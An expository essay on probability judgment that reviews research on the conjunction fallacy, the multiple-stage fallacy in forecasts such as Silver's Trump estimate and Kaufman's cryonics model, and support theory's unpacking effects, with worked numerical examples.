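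Tversky and Kahneman found that asking people to estimate one more part separately can make the conjunction fallacy much less common. In another version of the heart-attack problem, they asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. The share fell to 31% in a group that also estimated the percentage of men over 55 before estimating the combination.

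A different change of wording had a similar effect. When the survey covered 100 men and the questions asked how many of the 100 fit each description, 25% of students made the error. It fell to 11% among students who also estimated the number over 55 beforehand. (Kahneman and Tversky's 1996 paper attributes this last drop to reversing the order of the questions, but the original paper describes the extra estimate.)

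In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) had drawn the much broader conclusion from results like these that most supposed errors in probabilistic reasoning don't violate probability theory. On one school's view, probability applies only to repeatable events, so the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller has no meaning, and a judgment about it can't be wrong. He held that researchers can make the errors disappear by distinguishing single cases from frequencies.

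Kahneman and Tversky answered that the conjunction rule doesn't depend on how one interprets probability. Most people would call it a mistake to deny that a particular person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, even if they couldn't put a number on either. They also pointed out that their earlier paper had shown that asking for a count of people reduces the error. They thought this was because people picture a group of 100 and can see that one set lies inside the other. This cue is missing when different people judge the whole and the part, so they predicted that counting would not reduce the error in that case, and tested this in the experiment with 1,000 women.

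### Did people misunderstand the question?

Some critics think people gave sensible answers to a question the researchers hadn't meant to ask. People may have read "Linda is a bank teller", placed next to the longer statement, as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". It would then be reasonable for them to rank the feminist bank teller higher if they thought more than half of the bank tellers who resemble Linda are feminists.

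Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* quotes a common reply, that most bank tellers are probably not active feminists, even those who went to anti-nuclear demonstrations. This reply is weakened by the 2021 experiment, in which participants estimated that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, so many of them might have thought the same of bank tellers like her. Tversky and Kahneman's other evidence is stronger. In separate evaluation, the two statements are on different lists, so the longer one can't suggest the narrow reading, but the ranks were the same. And 57% still made the error when the statement said "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement".

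Three groups of people each rated one statement about Linda, along with a comparison statement common to all groups, on a scale from 1 to 9. "Bank teller" got 3.3, "bank teller whether or not she is a feminist" got 3.9, and "feminist bank teller" got 4.5. The first two ratings differ even though the statements describe the same event. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people heard "whether or not" as a hint that Linda leaned towards feminism. It may also have reminded them that a bank teller can be a feminist.

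Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, raise a different objection, that "probability" in ordinary speech can also mean plausibility or credibility. They rely on the conversational principle that listeners expect whatever a speaker tells them to be relevant. If the question is mathematical, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because logic alone shows that she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. So listeners look for a meaning of "probability" that makes the description relevant.

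Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and had them explain "probability" as if to someone with poor German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and 12 of them gave no mathematical explanation. In another experiment, some students in Salzburg first rated how typical Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller, so that they would already have used the description and would not repeat themselves when asked about probability. Of these students, 59% broke the conjunction rule, compared with 88% of those who went straight to the probability question. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students for frequencies instead, none broke the rule, and only 1 of 55 explanations of "frequency" was non-mathematical.

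Part of the advantage of frequencies comes from the kind of answer people give rather than from the wording. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that people obey the conjunction rule about 30 percentage points more often when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements. They put the total difference between the usual probability version of the Linda problem and the frequency version at about 70 points, but the first asks for ranks and the second asks for estimates.

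If they are right, many participants made no error of reasoning. But if a forecaster takes "how probable is this?" to mean "how plausible is this story?", nobody should use the answer as a probability, and it is likely to be too high when the story is good.

### An experiment designed by both sides

Hertwig had also argued that "and" is ambiguous. "We invited friends and colleagues" means that people of both kinds came, not that each guest was both a friend and a colleague. Someone who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" that way will rightly give a larger number than for bank tellers alone. He had tested this with three groups of 30 students in Munich, who estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit a description. The average estimates were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for bank tellers and active feminists, and 125 for bank tellers "who are" active in the feminist movement. The error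 seemed to disappear when the wording made clear that each woman had to be both.

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the question with joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, with a different group of participants for each description. The crucial phrase was "bank tellers and are feminists", which Hertwig thought would remove the error and Kahneman thought would not. The experiments also varied how many unrelated descriptions, such as "high school teachers", participants estimated at the same time. The table gives the average answers, with those from the 2021 replication in the last row.

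| Experiment | Unrelated descriptions | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five, with all six ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

When other descriptions were on the page, the clearer phrase made no difference and the error remained, as Kahneman had expected. When the description appeared alone, the clearer phrase removed the error, as Hertwig had expected. This result completely surprised Kahneman. He proposed that a single description encourages people to read it carefully, while comparing several encourages them to judge by resemblance. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor.

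Hertwig also noticed that the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3 between the second experiment and the third, while the estimate for bank tellers who "are" feminists hardly moved. The gap opened because people gave the simple event a lower estimate when they had to compare it with descriptions that suited Linda better, without the detailed event becoming more convincing.

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of the experiment with 1,032 American adults and no unrelated descriptions. In 2001, the clearer phrase had removed the error under that condition, but this time the error appeared with both phrases and was the same size. Their groups were more than twice as large as those in 2001, so this is fairly good evidence that the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the Linda result.

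A second character, James, was a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, meant to seem like an artist and unlike a Republican. His description produced the error in some conditions in 2001, but not at all in 2021. The average estimates were 18 Republicans out of 100, and 15 or 16 who were both Republicans and artists. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that James fits his stereotype less well than Linda fits hers, since people thought only 36 of 100 people like him were artists. So not every detailed description triggers the error.

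The dispute about "and" continued in the meantime. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) took the argument further in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*. In *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, Tentori and Crupi (2011) questioned whether it was tenable. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson had already tested how people read the word in problems like Linda's. Most took it to require both parts, whether the question asked for probabilities or frequencies, and people who read it that way still made the error.

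More recently, Tentori and her collaborators have argued that the error depends on how much the description raises the probability of the added detail, not on how probable that detail is. To take an invented example, Linda almost certainly owns shoes, but the description doesn't make this any more likely, so on their account few people should judge "a bank teller who owns shoes" more probable than "a bank teller". *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) identifies a confound in the experiments behind this claim. The details that the description supported were also the ones relevant to the conversation, so either the support or the relevance could have caused the error.

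### Bets

Asking people to bet avoids the word "probability", and someone who wants to win has no reason to prefer the more plausible story. More than half of Tversky and Kahneman's students still chose to bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller, although anyone who won that bet would also have won a bet that she was a bank teller.

The same thing happened in a game without a story, where the chances can be calculated. Tversky and Kahneman offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence of colours turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. The shorter sequence has about a 12.5% chance of appearing and the longer one about 8.1%, so choosing the longer one reduces the chance of winning by about a third. Of the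 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who only imagined playing.

People accepted the logic more readily with the die than with Linda once it was explained. Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students two arguments, one that the longer sequence can't win unless the shorter one does and the other that the longer sequence better matches the colours of the die. The first argument is valid, and 76% chose it. When the researchers did the same for Linda with 58 other students, 65% preferred the argument that she is more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

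## Judging the steps and multiplying: the multiple-stage fallacy

A stagewise product can be small even when no single step looks unlikely. Someone estimating the chance that a start-up will be sold for a large sum might consider whether it gets funding, its product works, customers buy it and a bigger company makes an offer. If they give each step a probability of one half, the stagewise product is about 6%. Yudkowsky thinks such figures are usually too low. He first called the mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people who make it often cite the conjunction fallacy, but renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy after someone pointed out a problem with the name.

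His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election predictions. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to get through six stages with at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, then gave him about 75%, while Silver's figures implied 25%. After Trump won, Silver called his early forecasts overconfident, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, but added that it is hard to judge a probabilistic forecast from a single event.

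Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later and more cautious article, accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. It says the likely error was claiming that, even after four successes, Trump would have at best an even chance at each remaining stage. The comparison with the market is still a little unfair to Silver, because by March the bettors knew how Trump had passed the four stages and what his rivals had done. Nobody could have known that in August just by supposing that he would pass them.

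### Supposing that the earlier steps have happened

Yudkowsky mainly blames a failure to condition. Some forecasters multiply the probabilities they would give each step today, instead of estimating each one on the assumption that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Others know this rule but don't revise their probabilities enough.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a project needs five steps. With probability 0.3 the world is favourable to the project, and each step has a 0.95 chance of success. Otherwise each step has only a 0.3 chance. The forecaster doesn't know which kind of world this is, so each step considered on its own has a probability of

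(0.3 × 0.95) + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.495

Multiplying five of these gives 3%. The true probability of all five successes is

(0.3 × 0.95⁵) + (0.7 × 0.3⁵) = 0.232 + 0.002 = 0.234

which is 23%, almost eight times as high. Both figures come from the same beliefs about the world. As with the two bags picked by a coin flip, each success is evidence for the better case, and the forecaster who gets 3% has ignored it. Here a success is about three times as likely in the favourable world as in the other.

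| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, given the earlier successes | Chance that this step succeeds | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.674 | 0.334 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.827 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.906 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.935 | 0.234 |

The steps can depend on each other even when the events are unrelated, because the same person is judging them all. An investor who bets against the market on three unrelated companies and loses each time has reason to hesitate before the fourth bet, because the losses are evidence of poor judgment even if they reveal little about the fourth company. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks five steps unlikely, and then imagines a favourable world in which the first three succeed, should suspect that in that world their own general outlook is wrong and whoever gave those steps higher probabilities understands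 the subject better.

This is hard to do well, because a forecaster can know that someone else's outlook has worked better without being able to reason from it. The forecaster can raise the later probabilities but has little basis for deciding by how much.

#### Experiments on supposing and learning

Two sets of experiments have tested whether people revise their beliefs less when they suppose something than when they learn it. Under the laws of probability, the revision should be the same in both cases.

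Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton undergraduates about states that Bill Clinton won or lost in the 1992 presidential election. One group learned the result in one state from a website and then judged how likely Clinton was to have had the same result in another state. A second group only supposed the first result, and a third judged the other state with no information about the first. The average estimates were 0.64 for those who learned the result, 0.53 for those who supposed it and 0.51 for those with no information, so supposing had almost no effect. Clinton's results in the two states matched in 60% of the pairs, so the students who learned the first result were about right on average and the others were too low.

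Each group had only 20 students, and they judged one step at a time rather than a chain of steps. Zhao and colleagues also ran two experiments with cards that had an animal and a coloured square on the same side. Students who saw one half of a card judged the other half more accurately than students who only supposed what the first half showed. But the two groups' average answers were almost the same, so supposing made people less accurate without lowering their answers overall.

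In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) tested a larger sample of 450 British adults online. Participants knew the mix of blue and orange balls in each of two bags. A computer picked one of the bags at random and drew a ball from it. Some participants saw the ball's colour and then judged how likely it was to have come from each bag, and their answers were off by 7.2 percentage points on average. Others made the same judgement while only supposing that the ball was a certain colour, and they were off by about 11 points.

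Both groups gave the evidence too little weight, and those who only imagined it gave it even less. Aina and colleagues measure this with an exponent that is 1 when evidence gets its full weight. It was 0.76 for people who saw the ball and 0.63 for those who imagined it. A colour that should make one bag four times as likely as the other would therefore make it about 2.9 times as likely for the first group and 2.4 times for the second. Imagining the evidence added more error when the evidence was stronger. This matters for a chain of steps, because a success that the forecaster thought very unlikely is strong evidence.

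If the forecaster in the five-step example discounted every imagined success as much as these people discounted an imagined ball, the product would be 15% instead of 23%. A forecaster who, like the Princeton students, barely updated would get close to 3%. These figures are only illustrations, since people in both experiments supposed one thing at a time.

A third group in the bag experiment judged the case of a blue ball and the case of an orange ball side by side. They did about as well as people who saw the ball, but only when the bags mirrored each other, for example with 70% blue in one and 70% orange in the other. With other mixes, the comparison didn't help. Imagining a step's failure alongside its success therefore probably won't help forecasters condition on the step in most cases, because success and failure are seldom equally strong evidence. Before the experiment, only one of 38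 academic economists predicted that people who judged both cases in advance would be less accurate than people who saw the ball.

#### Errors in what the forecaster supposes

A forecaster can also go wrong by forgetting what the earlier steps already include. Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that a house will be ready by December by multiplying the probabilities of "the builder finishes by December" and "no strike delays the work". If the builder finishes by December, the house is ready, so any strike must have been too short to matter. Giving the second step a probability of 0.7 therefore counts the risk of a strike twice. The forecaster can avoid this by redefining the first step as "the builder would finish by December if nobody went on strike".

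Conditioning doesn't always raise the later probabilities. If a team has survived three problems only by fixing each one after it did damage, that is a reason to doubt it will prevent the fourth. A forecaster who ignores this will get a product that is too high. Yudkowsky's claim therefore needs the further assumption that success at one step usually makes success at the others more likely.

### Avoiding probabilities near 1

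Even a forecaster who conditions properly may hesitate to assign a probability of 0.95 or 0.99. Yudkowsky thinks people tend to choose probabilities in the middle of the range. A long chain can be likely only if almost every step is nearly certain, so this habit distorts the estimate more as the chain gets longer.

| Number of steps | Probability each step needs for the whole to reach 50% | Highest possible product if no step goes above 0.9 | Highest possible product if no step goes above 0.8 |
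|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Someone who never gives a step a probability above 0.8 can't give any ten-step event more than an 11% chance. In the five-step example, the correct probabilities for the last two steps were 0.91 and 0.94, although each step seemed at most 50% likely at the start.

Arbital suggests that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this error. To match the market's 75% in March 2016, a forecaster would have needed to give about 80% to Trump winning enough delegates and 90% to his then getting through the party convention. Without the market price as support, both numbers might have seemed overconfident to people who know that events given a 90% probability often happen less than 90% of the time.

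One commenter on Yudkowsky's post said they saw no particular evidence that this happens often, and worried more about people who are too confident in oversimplified models. Another pointed out that a tiny product is itself a very confident answer. Someone who gives each of ten steps a probability of 0.6 may feel cautious throughout, but ends up giving the event a 99.4% chance of not happening.

People arguing that something will go wrong can make this mistake as easily as people arguing that nothing will happen. Suppose someone claims that a method for keeping AI systems safe will probably fail because it must survive two dozen changes between testing and real use. If it has a 0.95 chance of surviving each change, and the chances are independent, it has only a 29% chance of surviving them all. But a method that has survived the first twenty changes may have done so because it is robust in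 general, in which case its chance of surviving the next one is well above 0.95. For an overall chance of 90% with 24 independent changes, the method would need a 0.996 chance of surviving each one. Few people would give that figure for a change considered by itself, though they might readily accept that a robust method exists.

### Routes that skip a listed step

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the probability that every listed step happens, but the event may also happen without some of them. Trump, for example, won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention.

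Suppose a town will get a new bridge by 2030 if the council funds it, which has a 0.5 chance, and the builder then finishes on time, which has a 0.6 chance. Multiplying these gives 0.30. But if the council refuses, the national government has a 0.2 chance of paying instead, and the builder is just as likely to finish on time. That route adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the town's chance of getting the bridge is 0.36.

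In general, when the listed steps together are enough to bring the event about,

P(event) = P(all the steps) + P(not all the steps) · P(event | not all the steps)

The last term can't be negative, so a correct product is a lower bound on the probability of the event. The bound can fail if the steps together aren't enough to bring about the event. A bridge with money and a builder may still not open if inspectors close it, so multiplying the probabilities of those two steps can give too high a number. The bound also isn't guaranteed if the forecaster has misjudged the probabilities of the steps.

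Missing routes matter most when the product is small. If the product is 60% and the event would still happen in 5% of the remaining cases, the true figure is 62%. If the product is 1% and the same 5% applies to the remaining cases, the true figure is about 6%. Anyone who reports a very low product therefore needs to be nearly sure that no other route exists. People who list obstacles also tend to leave out strokes of luck. They may include a recession that would stop a project but not a boom that would rescue one in trouble.

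#### Missing routes compared with neglected dependence

Neglecting the dependence between steps can distort a stagewise estimate more than leaving out alternative routes, which critics often raise first. In the five-step example, ignoring dependence lowered the answer from 23% to 3%. If the forecaster had treated the steps as independent, with a 0.495 chance each, but allowed that one in five failed steps could be bypassed, the answer would have risen from 3% to only 7.5%. About half of all failed steps would have to be bypassed for alternative routes alone to raise it to 23%.

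Bypassing failed steps raises the probability more than dependence does when the steps have little in common. Suppose each of five steps has a 0.6 chance in one world and a 0.4 chance in another, and the two worlds are equally likely. The naive product is 3.1% and the true probability is 4.4%. Bypassing a fifth of failed steps, with no dependence, would raise the figure to 7.8%. A forecaster therefore has to judge how much the steps share. Dependence usually matters more when all the listed steps are close to the event itself. The event could hardly happen without such steps, so it is reasonable to treat them as required, and the remaining danger is judging them as if they were unrelated.

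### Choosing how many steps to list

Any step can be divided further. "The product works" can become "the prototype works", "the factory can make it", "the regulator approves it" and "it doesn't break in the first year". A coherent forecaster who gave the original step a 0.5 chance would give the four parts about 0.84 each on average, so that their product is still 0.5. A forecaster who gives each of them a cautious 0.7 gets 0.24, less than half the original figure. Dividing the step added no information, but it lowered the result because the forecaster chose a middling number for every part.

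This leaves room for manipulation, and Yudkowsky warns that motivated sceptics will be tempted to list more stages. His "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016).

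Kaufman denies being a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work, set a threshold probability before building the model, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it. But he accepts that he distorted his first version by including so many kinds of "other" problem that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He corrected this in a later version, and reports that Yudkowsky still considered it a trick.

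### The case for multiplying

The chain rule holds for any number of steps, and the errors described above all concern the probabilities people choose or the list of steps they multiply over. Kaufman agrees that people can mislead themselves with the method but thinks it is probably a good one in general.

Kaufman's answers to Yudkowsky's objections show how to multiply the steps carefully. He had stated in his original post that each probability was conditional on everything above it on the list having gone right. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his preserved brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He also considered other routes, and put physical revival, as opposed to scanning and simulating the brain, under 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue are toxic. With no serious alternative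 to the main route, the product of its steps' probabilities is close to the total probability of success.

He concedes that it is really hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His model had about 30 probabilities, and a commenter under Yudkowsky's post doubted that anyone could adjust them all properly for the success of earlier steps. By the commenter's estimate, the model implied only about a 3% chance that preserving someone and keeping them preserved would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. That would also make later problems less likely, including the biggest one, that nobody ever develops the technology to extract the information from the brain.

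Some events do need many things to go right, and people who judge them with a single number may overlook this, as Bar-Hillel's bets suggest. Kaufman argues that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's plans to go more smoothly than similar plans have gone. A forecaster who says "30%" without listing the steps may have missed a step that is nearly impossible.

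A list also makes disagreements easier to find. Two people who both say 10% may disagree about every step, and the gap between an estimate of 2% and one of 40% may come from a single step. Kaufman published a later version of his estimates alongside other people's so that readers could compare them line by line. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy" because they thought it let a critic dismiss an estimate for having many stages without saying which probability was wrong or which route was missing.

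### Examples and measurements

Kaufman pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing. One was Silver's Trump forecast, which turned out badly, and the other was Kaufman's own, which nobody can score yet. Yudkowsky also chose the Trump forecast after it had gone wrong. Low forecasts of events that later happened will look too low, whatever method produced them. A fair test would collect forecasts made by multiplying stage probabilities before the outcomes were known, then check how often the events occurred.

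The experiments on supposing are better evidence, but only for one part of the argument. They measured errors in single conditional judgments and did not directly measure how far a product of five or ten such judgments falls below the truth. Yudkowsky relies on observation and argument for the claims that people avoid high probabilities and that sceptics add stages. Where other routes exist, the point about missing routes follows from the rules of probability and needs no experiment, though the size of the underestimate varies from case to case.

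In favor of multiplying, Kaufman cites conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate how many people who see an offer will buy. Kaufman says that estimating the share of people who pass each stage and multiplying the shares does much better than guessing the overall rate directly. But a business can count how many of the people who reached each stage went on to the next, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier stages. It doesn't have to imagine how a surprising success at one stage would change the odds at the next, which is the hard part of forecasting a single event.

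Another defence comes from someone who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting project whose most accurate participants were known as superforecasters. In a remark quoted under Yudkowsky's post, this person recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time" and that nobody seemed to think it inaccurate. The remark includes no scores for those forecasts.

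## Judging separate routes and adding: support theory and unpacking

Splitting an event into successive steps tends to lower people's estimate of its probability, while splitting it into separate ways it could happen usually raises the estimate. Tversky and Koehler (1994) report a typical case in *Support Theory*, where people estimated the probability that a death in the United States had a particular cause. One group gave 58% for natural causes. Other people gave 18% for cancer, 22% for heart attack and 33% for any other natural cause. These three categories cover all natural causes and don't overlap, so the estimates should total 58%, but they total 73%.

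Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity, meaning that the judged probabilities of the parts add up to more than the judged probability of the whole. We can't tell from subadditivity alone which figure is wrong. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists annual American deaths by cause: about 1,740,000 from disease, 113,000 from accidents, 25,000 from suicide and 19,000 from homicide. By that count about 92% of deaths were natural, so both groups' estimates were too low, and the sum of the parts was closer.

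### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler explain this by saying that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The description "death from a natural cause" contains an implicit "or", because it covers cancer and heart attacks without naming them. Unpacking makes the "or" explicit, as in "death from cancer, a heart attack or some other natural cause".

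In the theory, each description has a degree of support, a number for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A rather than B is true is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. Unpacking a description leaves its support the same or raises it. In the original version of the theory, the support for an explicit list is the sum of the supports for its items.

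An invented example shows how subadditivity arises. Suppose the only possible causes of a train delay are a signal fault, a staff shortage and bad weather, and a commuter's support is 6 for "the train will be on time" and 2 for each cause. If asked about a delay without mention of the causes, the commuter thinks less about some of them, and the support for "the train will be late" is 4, less than the causes' total of 6.

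| What the commuter judges | Calculation | Judged chance of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| "The train will be late" | 4 / (4 + 6) | 40% |
| "The train will be late because of a signal fault, a staff shortage or bad weather" | 6 / (6 + 6) | 50% |
| Each cause separately, then added | 3 × 2 / (2 + 7) | 67% |

The last row is highest because the alternative is now vague too. When the commuter judges the signal fault alone, the alternative is "no signal fault", which covers a staff shortage, bad weather and a punctual train. These would have a support of 10 if named one by one, but have only 7 in this example when lumped together. The signal fault therefore gets 22% instead of 17%, and the probabilities of the other two causes rise in the same way.

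The formula also implies that the judged probabilities of A against B and of B against A add up to 1, even if different people judge them. So there should be no excess when there are only two possibilities.

### Doctors and unnamed possibilities

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average put "none of the above" at 50%. The others saw a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. They gave those three diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these four options cover the same possibilities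 as "none of the above" in the short list. The probability given to gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one.

Redelmeier and colleagues offer two reasons why unpacking has this effect. A list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten. For example, forecasters who judged only a break in relations with the Soviet Union may have forgotten that Poland could be invaded. A list can also draw attention to possibilities people already had in mind. Nearly all doctors would think of appendicitis in this patient, so forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

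In a second test, forgetting was unlikely to affect the answers. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. These outcomes cover every possibility, but their probabilities add up to 164% instead of 100%. Each average was also too high compared with the frequency among actual patients in the medical literature.

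Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people overrate whatever they are asked about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto and asked half for the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital and the other half for the chance that he would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%. These add up to 99%, close to the 100% that support theory predicts, whereas overrating both outcomes would have pushed the total above 100%.

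The wording also affected what care people recommended. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache who was taking steroids for lupus. When the text named sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

### The 1997 revision

The original theory puts all the excess in the step from an implicit "or" to an explicit one. If people judged "cancer, a heart attack or some other natural cause" as one item, they should give it the same support as its three parts added together. Rottenstreich and Tversky revised this in 1997, because people often give an explicit list less than that. For an event A that consists of A₁ and A₂, the revised rule is

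s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In the train example, the support for a delay from one of the three named causes could now be anywhere from 4 to 6. At 5, the judged chance is 45%, between the figure for a delay with no cause named and the 50% that the original theory gives. Rottenstreich and Tversky suggested that people may mentally repack the named possibilities into one category, or start from one of them and add too little for the rest. Tversky and Kahneman proposed the same kind of insufficient adjustment to explain judgments about marbles.

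A forecaster can therefore get three different estimates from the same beliefs, by judging the event as a whole, by judging a list of routes to it as one event, or by judging each route separately and adding the probabilities. The last method usually gives the highest estimate, and most decomposed estimates of a disjunctive event use it.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

Engineers analyse failures with fault trees, diagrams that branch from a failure into its possible causes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied whether people notice when a tree is incomplete. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch accounts for. Other students saw trees with three of the branches missing.

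Anyone who noticed the cuts should have counted the missing failures under "other", but hardly anyone did. The third column of the table below shows what people would say if the missing branches had never existed, calculated by dropping the starting system, ignition and mischief from the full-tree answers and scaling up the rest to add to 100.

| Branch | Students who saw the full tree | Full-tree answers without the missing branches, scaled up | Students who saw the pruned tree |
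|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Other | 7.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 |

The last two columns are nearly the same. The figure for "other" should have risen to 46.8, but it rose only to 14.0. With the opposite three branches missing, it should have been 61.1, but students gave 22.7.

Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience gave 21.5 when they should have given 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since scaling up would have given only 9.7, so the mechanics recovered some of what was missing. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, too few to support much of a comparison.

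These are shares of a fixed total, so they don't show whether a longer list makes the failure itself seem more likely. In a second study, people who saw pruned trees gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start than people who saw the full tree.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low figures for "other". People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which causes belong under which branch, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The first two contributed, but the third did not. Telling people that a list may be incomplete is therefore unlikely to help much if they can't think of what is missing.

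### Alternatives to what happened in history

Unpacking can also change judgments about how history might have gone. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied professional observers of world politics, including their views of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Experts committed to a general theory of why things happen tended to dismiss the idea that an outcome they could already explain had nearly gone another way. But when experts considered specific alternatives one at a time, many were surprised to find them quite possible, and the total probability they gave to the alternatives went up.

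Tetlock and Lebow think this openness is risky, because the more effort experts put into imagining other outcomes, the more likely they are to give too much probability to too many of them. But nobody can check how likely a war over Cuba was, and the exercise may have improved the estimate of an expert who thought peace was inevitable. It has gone too far once the probabilities of the actual outcome and its alternatives add up to more than 100%, but up to that point the numbers don't show whether it has.

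### When naming cases lowers the estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, mention an earlier experiment in which students gave "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" a lower probability than "death from a natural cause". In their own study, 162 students in England and North Carolina judged a series of statements, including one about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", which names a typical pet for her to hate, or "horses or some other types of pets", which names an untypical one.

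Across the series, the average estimate was 56 with no example, 57 with a typical one and 45 with an untypical one. Another group read the untypical examples in a list of words to memorise, then judged the plain question and gave an average of 55. Untypical examples such as horses lowered the estimate only when they were part of what people had to judge.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that people read a broad category as if it contained only its typical members, so naming a typical member doesn't change their estimate, while naming an atypical one makes them consider something improbable. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Naming typical examples had no effect and naming atypical ones lowered the judged probability, which they say support theory can't explain as it stands.

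These results fit Carlson and Yates's proposal that people sometimes average the parts of an "or" when they should add them, which would explain why people rank "A or B" as less likely than A. In another experiment, people who read about Linda found "journalist" better supported than "journalist or realtor". Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people may add when they think about how often things happen and average when they judge by resemblance.

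Support theory's prediction that the probabilities people give to two opposite possibilities add up to 100% also fails in some cases. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) asked some people how probable it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and asked others about the reverse. The average answers added up to less than 100%. Most people know almost nothing about either freezing point, and having little evidence for a statement seems to have lowered their estimate even though they had no more evidence for the opposite.

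So the effect of a list depends on its entries and on how people judge them. A far-fetched entry can lower their estimate if they judge the list as a single event, but it can only raise the total if they judge each entry separately and then add.

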